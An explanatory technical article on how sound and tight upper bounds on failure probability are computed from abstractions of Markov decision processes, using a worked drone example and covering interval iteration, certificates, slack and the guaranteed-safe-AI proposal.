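# Soundness and tightness of upper bounds on failure probability computed from abstractions

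## What an upper bound on failure probability is and why it is computed from an abstraction

An upper bound on failure probability is a number that the probability of a given failure cannot exceed. Engineers and regulators want such bounds for systems whose failures kill people or destroy property. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys the uses of one family of tools for computing them. It gives the example of safety integrity levels, which are acceptable probabilities or rates of failure that underlie various technical standards. In an early case, analysts checked two airbag designs against the applicable standards and traced the causes of the violations.

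A failure probability is defined relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings evolve. The analyst marks some states of the model as unacceptable, and the failure probability is the probability that a run of the model ever reaches one of those states, or reaches one within a stated time. A computer can calculate this to high precision for a small model but often not for a large one, so the verifier (the program or procedure that does the checking) uses an abstraction, a smaller model that omits detail but still allows everything the original allows. The abstraction's worst-case failure probability is therefore an upper bound on the original's, though it may be much too high.

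### A model small enough to solve by hand

The simplest models of this kind are Markov chains, which consist of a set of states, each with one probability distribution over the next state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a state may have several distributions to choose from, and something outside the model's probabilities determines the choice. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

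As an example with invented numbers, suppose a delivery drone on a single flight can be in one of four states: flying normally, flying with a fault, landed or crashed. The flight starts in the first state. The last two are final, and crashing is the failure.

| Current state | Choice | Next: fault | Next: landed | Next: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying normally | only one | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
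| Flying with a fault | land at once | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Flying with a fault | fly on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model does not assign probabilities to the choice between landing at once and flying on. Such a choice is called nondeterminism. An adversary is a rule that resolves it, possibly using the whole history of the run so far. An adversary need not be hostile, and is also called a policy, strategy or scheduler. Once the adversary is fixed, only chance remains, and the drone has a single failure probability. This probability is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 if the drone always lands at once, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it always flies on, and 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.055 if it tosses a fair coin to decide.

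The failure probability of an MDP is therefore a range, from the minimum to the maximum reachability probability. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) defines these as the infimum and supremum, over all adversaries, of the probability of reaching the target states. For the drone, they are 0.01 and 0.1.

With one choice to resolve, trying every adversary is easy. A model with a hundred two-way choices already has 2¹⁰⁰ adversaries that ignore history, so tools use value iteration instead. It relies on the fact that some adversary that looks only at the current state always attains the optimum. The procedure gives every failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly recomputes each remaining state from its successors:

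new value of *s* = the largest, over the choices in *s*, of the sum of (probability of moving to *s′*) × (old value of *s′*)

The minimum is computed the same way, with "smallest" in place of "largest". In the first round for the drone, the fault state gets the larger of 0.05 and 0.5, which is 0.5, while normal flight stays at 0. In the second round, normal flight gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and after that nothing changes. After *n* rounds, each state's value is the worst-case probability of failure within *n* steps. For a drone in normal flight, that probability is 0 within one step and 0.1 within two or more.

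### Which end of the range matters

The maximum failure probability is the relevant figure when an attacker makes the choices or when nobody knows how they will be made. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe security work in which the nondeterminism represents an attacker's possible actions. The worst-case adversary is then a useful result in itself, because it describes an optimal attack. One early study generated such attacks for working out a bank card's PIN through a sequence of calls to a programming interface. The maximum also applies when the choices represent something unknown, such as the order in which independent processes run. If a developer cannot say what the drone's software does after a fault, the figure to report is the maximum, 0.1.

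The minimum matters when the choices are made by a controller that is still being designed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear shift in recent years from checking finished systems towards synthesising controllers, especially in robotics. In the drone example, the calculation gives a minimum failure probability of 0.01 and the instruction that achieves it, which is to land at once. The figure holds only if the drone follows that instruction. Once the controller is built, its choices are fixed and any remaining nondeterminism comes from the surroundings, so the analyst needs the maximum again.

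*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same distinction by asking whether a property holds for all resolutions of the nondeterminism or for some resolution. The drone's crash probability, for example, is below 0.05 for some adversaries but not for all. When a defender and an attacker both make choices, the natural model is a game between them.

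Even an exact maximum can be pessimistic, because an adversary may depend on information that nobody in the real system would have. Hensel and colleagues give the example of the code-guessing game Mastermind, which an adversary that knows the secret can win trivially. Models with partial observation restrict the adversary to what it could observe. Some of the excess in a worst-case figure can therefore be present before any abstraction is applied.

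### Why the full model is out of reach

The number of states in a model multiplies as components are added. Volk and colleagues model a cooperative children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With two trees of two fruits each and the raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The real game, with four trees of four fruits each, has around 22,500. The fruit accounts for much of the increase, since the two smaller trees have 3 × 3 = 9 possible conditions and the four larger ones have 5⁴ = 625. This growth is called state-space explosion. A machine with twenty components, each with ten possible conditions, has 10²⁰ combinations.

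Even very large models can sometimes be checked. Analysts of the Bluetooth protocol built and checked models with more than 10¹⁰ states, helped by a regularity that let the models be stored compactly. But a model with an unbounded counter has infinitely many states, and one with positions, speeds or temperatures has a continuum of them. No program can visit all the states of either kind of model one by one.

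The usual remedy is to merge states. Kattenbelt and colleagues partition the states of the original, or "concrete", model into groups, so that every state falls in exactly one group. Each group becomes an abstract state. The probability of moving into a group is the sum of the probabilities of moving to its members. Their abstraction of a protocol by which devices choose network addresses had 881 states, compared with 838,905 in the concrete model, and its bounds on the expected completion time were within 3 per cent of the exact values.

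For the drone, suppose the abstraction forgets whether there is a fault. "Flying normally" and "flying with a fault" merge into "in the air", while landed and crashed stay separate. Three distributions now leave the merged state:

- land with probability 0.8, stay in the air with 0.2 (from normal flight);
- land with 0.95, crash with 0.05 (from a fault, landing at once);
- land with 0.5, crash with 0.5 (from a fault, flying on).

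The concrete drone had one open choice, which arose only after a fault, while the abstract drone has a three-way choice at every moment in the air. Merging added nondeterminism because it removed the information about whether the drone has a fault, which determined the row that applied, and did not replace it with a probability. Such a probability would be hard to assign because it depends on what has happened so far, which the abstraction does not record.

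Let *x* be the abstract drone's maximum crash probability. It satisfies *x* = max(0.2*x*, 0.05, 0.5), so *x* = 0.5. The adversary that attains this maximum treats the drone as faulty from take-off and flies on. This behaviour is spurious, because the concrete drone starts without a fault, and it raises the worst case from 0.1 to 0.5. An adversary can also pick the first row every time, as though each new fault had vanished, and the abstract drone then never crashes. The lower bound is therefore 0, while the true minimum is 0.01.

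The vocabulary for judging such results is short.

- A bound is sound if it errs only in the safe direction: an upper bound never lies below the true value, and a lower bound never above it.
- A bound is tight to the extent that it lies close to the true value, and the distance that remains is its slack (for the drone's maximum, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4).
- The gap is the upper bound minus the lower bound (here 0.5 − 0 = 0.5), and a verifier can compute it without knowing the true value.
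- A vacuous bound is sound but rules nothing out, like a failure probability of at most 1.

Even small models can yield vacuous bounds. Kattenbelt and colleagues give an MDP with seven states in which the minimum probability of reaching the target is 0.15. Merging the seven states into four and treating the result as an ordinary MDP shows only that this minimum lies between 0 and 1. Their method, which separates the choices created by merging from the original ones, narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5.

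Soundness depends on assumptions about the abstraction and the arithmetic. Even a bound that is sound for the world model can be lower than the real system's failure probability if the model omits a cause of failure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

These bounds matter to AI safety largely because of a proposal to require them before deployment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, can find failures but cannot rigorously quantify the remaining risk. They want AI systems to have quantitative guarantees, just as aircraft and nuclear plants must meet demanding certification standards.

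Their framework has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally with a certificate (a mathematical object from which an independent checker can confirm the result), that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Their Definition 3.1 then sets three conditions for a guaranteed safe system:

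1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and "if feasible" conservatively overapproximates them.

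The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification, whatever its inputs. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where a proof is out of reach, or nobody can define the bad behaviour formally, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computation increases. This is weaker than a sound bound, because the estimate can still be below the true probability when somebody relies on it. On their scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, inference that merely converges is at level 6, a method with a known rate of convergence is at 8, and a sound bound is at 9. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

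Abstraction enters through the "if feasible" clause. A world model that conservatively overapproximates allows everything that could happen and probably some things that could not, as the merged drone does. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a more abstract state space may make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate. Their formal definition also allows for abstraction. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than the single distribution of a plain stochastic model, and the verifier returns a set of values between 0 and 1, so "between 0 and 0.5" is a legitimate answer. They suggest using the same freedom to model people. The model would list a class of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier would have to check the specification against each one. This keeps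 the model readable but gives the adversary more choices.

Definition 3.1 does not require the bound to be tight. Only the formal version constrains tightness, by requiring the verifier's answer to lie in some permissible set. A bound of 1 would fail that requirement wherever the permissible risk is below 1, however safe the system was.

The agenda has changed since 2024. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aimed to show that advanced AI could work under such guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and revised in May 2026, Ammann judges a timely international consensus on this less likely and directs the money to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. The plan still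 includes upper bounds. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing, and the theory work aims at models whose states need not be finite in number or discrete.

A smaller version of the idea already exists for AI agents that act through software tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each action, computes an upper bound on the probability that it breaks a security policy, and blocks it if the bound exceeds a threshold. If the bound is sound and below the threshold, the true risk is below the threshold too. But the true risk can also be below the threshold when the bound is above it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is about to send out text that draws on two messages, and a classifier estimates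 that the first has a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the second 0.25. If we don't know how the two events are related, the probability that at least one message is confidential could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor has to block the action to remain sound. But if the second message is confidential only when the first is, the true probability is 0.45, and the monitor has blocked an action that was within the limit. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore want the bound to be tight enough not to disrupt legitimate work.

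The merged drone has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the regulator allows a crash probability of at most 0.2. The drone meets this limit under every adversary, since its true maximum is 0.1, but its certified upper bound is 0.5. A drone that really does crash on half its flights could have an equally valid certificate with the same bound, so the regulator cannot tell from the certificate whether a drone meets the limit.

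## What has to hold for a bound to be sound

The merged drone's bound of 0.5 is too loose to help the regulator, but it is sound. A bound that was too low would be worse, because somebody might rely on it. A verifier's report of "at most *p*" is a correct upper bound if every step in this chain holds:

real failure probability ≤ world model's maximum ≤ abstraction's maximum ≤ *p*

Each of the three inequalities is a premise that needs its own support. The people who receive the result usually see a certificate rather than the calculation, so a fourth premise is that somebody has checked the certificate correctly.

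| Premise | What establishes it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The world model covers the real system | Physics, measurement, expert audit, monitoring in use | The model omits a cause of failure or understates its probability |
| The abstraction covers the world model | A proof that every concrete adversary has an abstract counterpart | The abstraction drops or averages behaviour; the program that builds it has a bug |
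| The solver's number is not below the abstraction's maximum | An algorithm that bounds the value from above, with safe rounding | The solver stops early, rounds the wrong way or has a bug |
| The certificate was checked correctly | A small checker with a formal proof of correctness | The checker has a bug, or the certificate belongs to a different model |

An error in one step does not always make the final bound false, because slack in another step can offset it. If a faulty solver reported 0.3 for the merged drone, the result would be below the abstraction's maximum of 0.5 but still above the true probability of 0.1. However, confirming that 0.3 is a valid bound would require solving the concrete model.

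### From the real system to the world model

A proof alone cannot establish this premise, because the real system is not a mathematical object. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models formally proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws are at level 4. Even at level 4, those laws have to be accurate, so the specification would also require the system to stay within the domain where current theories are accurate.

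They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, a failure bound of *p* in the model becomes *p* + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ in reality. If the certified *p* and ε are both 10⁻⁶, the extra term is about 0.001 over a thousand steps, which is a thousand times the certified bound, and 0.63 over a million steps. This term depends only on ε and *n*, so a better abstraction or solver cannot reduce it.

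### From the world model to the abstraction

The abstraction's maximum failure probability is an upper bound on the concrete model's if, for every adversary of the concrete model, the abstraction has an adversary with the same failure probability. The abstract maximum is then taken over all the concrete failure probabilities. The abstraction may also have adversaries with no concrete counterpart, but including their failure probabilities cannot lower the maximum. For the same reason, the abstract minimum is a lower bound on the concrete minimum.

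The main step is finding the counterpart, which Kattenbelt and colleagues construct from conditional probabilities. The abstract adversary sees only the sequence of groups visited so far. It picks each available choice with the probability that the concrete run makes that choice, given that the run has passed through those groups. By induction on the number of steps, every sequence of groups then has the same probability in both models, so the probability of reaching the failure group is also the same.

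The concrete drone that always flies on after a fault has a counterpart in the merged model that picks the normal-flight row in the first step. If the drone is still in the air after that step, it must have a fault, so the counterpart switches to the fly-on row. The crash probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as in the concrete model. The spurious adversary that gives the bound of 0.5 is not the counterpart of any concrete adversary.

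The proof requires that the failure states form their own group and that every concrete distribution remain available as a choice in the abstraction. Replacing the choice with an average gives a smaller and more plausible model, but it breaks the second condition. Suppose an analyst guesses that a drone in the air is normal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise has a fault and flies on. The merged state then has a single distribution instead of a three-way choice: land with probability 0.77, stay in the air with 0.18, and crash with 0.05. The resulting crash probability is 0.05 / 0.82, or about 0.06. This is not an upper bound, because the true maximum is 0.1.

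Dalrymple and colleagues give a general definition of a sound abstraction that an analyst can check one step at a time. Any result of taking a step in the concrete model and then abstracting must also be allowed by abstracting first and then taking an abstract step. The program that builds the abstraction must produce one that meets this condition. Hensel and colleagues describe how Storm, for instance, can extract an abstraction directly from the text of a model by sending a series of logical problems to an external solver, so its bounds depend on both the extraction and the solver.

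### How a solver can report too low a number

The remaining step is to compute the abstraction's maximum failure probability. Each round of value iteration covers one more step, so a question about a fixed number of steps is answered after that many rounds. If the question is whether the system *ever* fails, the computed values rise towards the answer, and the program has to stop before reaching it. The standard algorithm therefore provides only lower bounds for unbounded time, as Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration*. This is dangerous for an analyst who wants an upper bound on failure, because the result is below the abstraction's maximum.

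The usual rule was to stop when the values from two successive rounds differed by less than some threshold. This doesn't guarantee that the values are close to the limit, because they can change slowly even when they are far from it.

Consider a system that in each step fails with probability 10⁻⁷, becomes permanently safe with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays as it is. One of the two events eventually happens, and they are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 1/2. Value iteration computes

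*x*ₙ = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷) *x*ₙ₋₁, starting from *x*₀ = 0,

which works out as *x*ₙ = ½ (1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ).

With an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program stops after one round because the value has risen only from 0 to 10⁻⁷. It returns 10⁻⁷, which is too low by a factor of five million.

A relative threshold, which compares the change with the current value, also stops the program too early. The change in round *n* is 10⁻⁷ × (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ⁻¹. It falls below a millionth of the current value once (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ drops to about 5/6, after some 912,000 rounds. The program then reports ½ × 1/6, or about 0.083. A regulator with a limit of 0.2 would approve the system on either figure, although the system fails half the time.

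Widely used tools have made errors of this size. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, tested three model checkers on a 41-state MDP with a true value of 0.5. All three failed. MRMC, for example, returned 0, and PRISM returned about 0.1943. The paper also found inaccuracies in standard benchmarks, so the problem also occurs in models that were not designed to expose it.

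### Bounding the value from above

Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, repair the stopping rule by running a second sequence downwards from 1. They had introduced the method two years earlier in *Reachability in MDPs*. Both sequences use the same update, and the true value always lies between them. The program stops when the gap is small enough and reports the upper number. In the example:

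| Rounds | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 912,000 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 10 million | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 69.1 million | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

When the relative rule stops, the upper and lower bounds from interval iteration are still almost as far apart as they were at the start. Narrowing the gap to 10⁻⁶ takes about 75 times as many rounds. Haddad and Monmege prove an upper limit on the number of rounds, which depends on the smallest probability in the model and on how many steps a run may need to reach a final state. For this example the limit is about 138 million rounds, twice the number needed.

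The sequence from above can get stuck at 1. If the faulty drone has a third choice, to hover, which leaves it in the same state with certainty, the update for that state becomes the largest of 0.05, 0.5 and the old value. An old value of 1 therefore stays at 1 after every update, so the bound remains sound but the gap never closes. On general MDPs the sequence from above often ends at this trivial bound, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018).

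The cause is an end component, a set of states in which an adversary can keep the run forever. For maximum probabilities, Haddad and Monmege merge each of the largest such sets into a single state and delete the choices that always stay inside it. If a set has no exit and contains no failure state, its maximum failure probability is 0. Both sequences then converge to the same answer. Abstractions are especially prone to this problem because whenever a concrete state moves with certainty to another member of its own group, the abstract state gets a choice that leads only back to itself.

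Quatmann and Katoen's *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes an upper bound without iterating down from 1. Suppose first that there is no nondeterminism. For each unsettled state, let *x* be the probability of failing within *k* steps and *y* the probability of still being unsettled after *k* steps. If *M* is the highest failure probability of any unsettled state, the state that attains it satisfies *M* ≤ *x* + *yM*, so *M* ≤ *x* / (1 − *y*). In the example, one round gives *x* = 10⁻⁷ and 1 − *y* = 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is exactly 1/2. Nondeterminism makes the method harder, because an adversary's best choices for *k* steps need not extend its best choices for *k* − 1.

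A third method is Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration. The algorithm runs ordinary value iteration, adds a small margin to the result and tests this guess with one more round of value iteration. If no state's value rises, the guess is proven to be an upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm refines the guess or goes back to iterating. In the example, a guess *u* changes by 10⁻⁷ × (1 − 2*u*) in one round, so every guess below 1/2 rises and fails the test. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies a related idea to one state at a time, fixing a guessed value there and iterating on the rest to find out whether the guess is too high or too low.

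An abstraction is a two-player game if it keeps the model's choices separate from those created by merging. In 2010, Kattenbelt and colleagues described the absolute and relative thresholds as common practice for stopping value iteration on such games. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2018) gave the first sound stopping criterion, which also relies on a second sequence that approaches the value from above. Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022) give the journal version under the same title.

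All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Storing 1/10 in the usual 64-bit format already introduces an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and such errors accumulate. Hensel and colleagues acknowledge that Storm's sound methods still used this arithmetic in 2020. Exact fractions avoid the problem but can grow very long. Safe rounding takes less computation. The program sets the processor to round up when computing upper bounds and down when computing lower ones, so rounding can loosen the bounds but cannot make them false.

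### Verified solvers and checkable certificates

An algorithm that is sound in theory can still fail when implemented. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and that one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs.

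In response, they proved a solver correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small trusted kernel rejects flawed proofs. The proof runs from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code with safe rounding. They built the code into an existing model checker, mcsta, and tested it on 49 benchmark cases with between 1 million and 100 million states. It ran about as fast as the unverified versions. The lower and upper bounds came within 10⁻⁶ of each other in every test, but the proof for the rounded version guarantees only that the true value lies between them, not that they will be close. The parser, the treatment of end components and a small piece of code that converts the probabilities remain unverified.

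The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and check each result. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the test from optimistic value iteration as a certificate. An upper-bound certificate assigns each state a number such that one round of value iteration raises none of these numbers. Value iteration starts from values at or below them. Larger inputs never give smaller outputs, and a round does not raise the certificate's numbers, so the values stay at or below them after every round. The limit of these values, which is the true maximum, is therefore also at or below the certificate's numbers.

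For the original drone, the list is 0.1 for normal flight, 0.5 for a fault, 0 for landed and 1 for crashed. A checker confirms that the larger of 0.05 and 0.5 is at most 0.5, and that 0.2 × 0.5 is at most 0.1. Changing the number for normal flight to 0.06 would make the check fail. The check can also reject true bounds. For example, 0.6 for a fault and 0.1 for normal flight are both high enough, but the check fails because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 exceeds 0.1. A failed check therefore leaves a bound unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

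Upper bounds on failure are easier to check than lower bounds. The hover choice doesn't invalidate an upper bound, since it leaves 0.5 at 0.5. Reversing the check is not enough for lower bounds, because hovering leaves a false value of 1 at 1, which passes the check. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second list of numbers, which shows that the run can make progress towards the target. Kohlen and colleagues worry that a checker would also need proof that the end components are gone, but this concern applies only to the lower bound.

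Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, wrote a checker that uses exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. Together, two algorithms solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. One uses exact fractions, and the other is interval iteration with safe rounding and a smoothing step that mixes old and new values. Plain floating-point interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Generating certificates usually took under a minute for models with up to 10⁵ states and usually ran out of time above 10⁷. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. Checking also exposed bugs in the new code in Storm.

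Even a perfect checker can confirm a bound for the wrong MDP if a mistake occurs when Storm builds the MDP from a higher-level description or when the files are exported and parsed. None of these steps has a correctness proof.

Farkas certificates, which *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares with fixed-point certificates, establish only that the value in the initial state meets one fixed threshold, which would be enough for a regulator with a single limit. Supermartingale certificates use a similar one-step argument for models with infinitely many states. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to games. These certificates prove that a controller stays in a safe region with at least a given probability whatever its opponent does.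 The paper's tool is a proof of concept, and the paper describes existing support for stochastic games as limited. Machine-checked proofs are also being extended to other methods, and *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) is another formalisation in Isabelle.

### Bounds that hold outright and bounds that hold with confidence

If the premises of the bounds described so far are true, the failure probability cannot exceed *p*. Simulation produces a weaker kind of bound. Suppose an analyst runs a model *n* times under one fixed adversary and sees no failure. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability under that adversary is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The 95 per cent refers to the procedure, so if many analysts repeated it, at most 5 per cent of them would get a bound below the true value. None of them could tell from their own data whether their bound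 was too low. A bound of 10⁻⁶ requires about three million runs without a failure, and it applies only to the adversary simulated.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one might conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is only 63 per cent, because a vehicle whose failures occur independently at exactly that rate has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record over a million miles. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous vehicles.

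Even a bound that is calculated outright has a confidence level if its inputs are estimated from data. If the estimated ranges for the transition probabilities contain the true values with 95 per cent confidence, a bound computed from those ranges also holds with 95 per cent confidence, however rigorous the solver. The report should then give both the bound *p* and the probability δ that the procedure yields a false bound. Suppose a developer collects data, computes the bound and deploys the system only if the bound is at most *p*. Over the randomness in both the data and the system's run, the probability that the developer deploys the system and it fails is at most *p* + δ. With *p* = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, nearly all of that total is δ.

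## What tightness means and where slack comes from

The slack in a bound is usually unknown, because measuring it would require solving the concrete model. Analysts therefore judge bounds by several substitute measures, and an abstraction can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Definition | Needs the true value? | Merged drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Upper bound minus true maximum | Yes | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
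| Gap | Upper bound minus lower bound | No | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Relative gap | Gap divided by upper bound | No | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| Average error | Mean gap over a chosen set of states | No | 0.5 for "in the air" alone, 0.17 if landed and crashed count too |

The true value lies between the bounds, so the slack cannot exceed the gap. But a wide gap doesn't prove that the upper bound is loose, because the lower bound may be the loose one, or the gap may include a real difference between the best and the worst adversary. The drone's gap of 0.5 consists of 0.4 of slack above the maximum, 0.01 of slack below the minimum, and 0.09 for the real range from 0.01 to 0.1. Kattenbelt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the minimum is almost 0 and the maximum almost 1. A single pair of bounds that covers both must then span almost the whole range from 0 to 1, even if the abstraction has lost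 almost nothing. They therefore compute one pair for the minimum and another for the maximum.

A gap must also be judged relative to the size of the probability. Bounds of 0.495 and 0.505 have a gap of 0.01 and determine the value to within about 2 per cent. If the true value is 10⁻⁶, the same gap allows an upper bound of about 0.01, which is ten thousand times too high. A solver that stops at a gap of 10⁻⁶ has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its tolerance is as large as the probability it is computing.

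The relative gap is the difference between the upper and lower bounds divided by the upper bound, which corrects for the size of the probability. Kattenbelt and colleagues stop refining once it falls below 10⁻⁴ at the initial state. Since the true probability is at least the lower bound, a relative gap of *r* means that the upper bound is at most 1/(1 − *r*) times the true probability, so theirs is at most about 0.01 per cent too high. The relative gap is uninformative when the lower bound is 0, because it is then 1 for any positive upper bound. Bounds of 0 and 10⁻⁹ therefore have the largest possible relative gap, even though they are tight enough to show that a failure probability meets a limit of 10⁻⁶.

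The average gap between bounds is useful for comparing methods, but a certificate usually concerns the state in which the system starts. If 999 regions have a gap of 0 and the starting region has a gap of 1, the average gap is only 0.001, but the certificate gives no information about the starting region. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) reports the average gap over all safe regions outside the goal, which is 0.156 for one of its abstractions of a wheeled robot. In a random sample of 100 of those regions, the average bounds on the probability of reaching the goal safely were 0.645 and 1.000, a gap of 0.355. The average upper bound on failure probability was therefore 0.355, but simulated runs from the same regions failed only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so nearly all of the gap was slack in that upper bound.

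### How merging adds risk

Kattenbelt and colleagues point out that if the lower and upper bounds on the same quantity differ, at least one of the adversaries that attain them makes a choice the concrete model does not allow. Merging states creates such choices only when the states behave differently. States with the same options, and the same total probability of moving to each group, can share an abstract state without loosening the bounds. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains that an arbitrarily small change to one probability can break this condition. Useful abstractions usually have to merge states that differ, and the adversary then picks the worst state in the group.

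One such pick may loosen the bound only slightly, but letting the adversary pick again at every visit often loosens it more. Suppose a machine runs for 100 steps. In 99 of them it is in a common condition and fails with probability 0.001 per step. In exactly one step it is in a rare condition and fails with probability 0.1. It survives all 100 steps with probability 0.9 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.815, so the true failure probability is about 0.185.

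Now merge the two conditions. The abstract state has no record of whether the rare condition has already occurred, so the adversary can choose it as often as it likes:

| Steps in which the adversary picks the rare condition | Failure probability over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 0.681 |
| 20 | 0.888 |
| 100 (the abstraction's maximum) | 0.99997 |

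The last row is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰. An adversary that always picks the common condition gives the lower bound, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. The machine does pass through the rare condition, so all the slack in the upper bound comes from letting the adversary pick that condition repeatedly. A single yes-or-no flag recording whether the rare condition has occurred would bring the maximum back to 0.185.

An abstraction can also lose information about how probabilities constrain one another. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six neighbouring regions and a random disturbance that falls into one of five equally likely ranges. From the starting region, the first range leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. An abstraction that stores a separate limit for each region allows a probability of at most 0.2 for regions 1 and 6, and at most 0.4 for each of the others.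 These limits permit probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for regions 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for the rest. The real system cannot behave like that, because the fifth range always leads to region 5 or 6.

If regions 1 to 3 were the failure states, the separate limits would give a vacuous one-step bound of 1. The probability of failure in one step would be at most 0.6, because only the first three disturbance ranges can lead to those regions.

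### Compounding over the horizon

Slack compounds over time in the same way as errors in the world model. If a system never fails but its abstraction allows a spurious failure with probability *e* in every step, the bound on failure over *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ.

This is at most *Te*, and close to *Te* when *Te* is small. As *Te* grows, it levels off towards 1.

| Spurious failure per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
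|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.095 | 0.99995 | practically 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 0.632 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

To certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ over a million steps, an analyst therefore has to keep the spurious part below about 10⁻¹² per step, and lower still if the system has some real risk. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in only about 28 hours.

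The same formula holds for models that do fail. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) call two states similar if they have the same labels (such as "failed") and each can match any move of the other with a move to a similar state, except with probability at most ε. They prove that the probabilities of any event over the next *k* steps from two similar states differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is because, when the two systems run side by side with their moves paired, the pair stays matched through each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and both runs show the same labels as long as it is matched.

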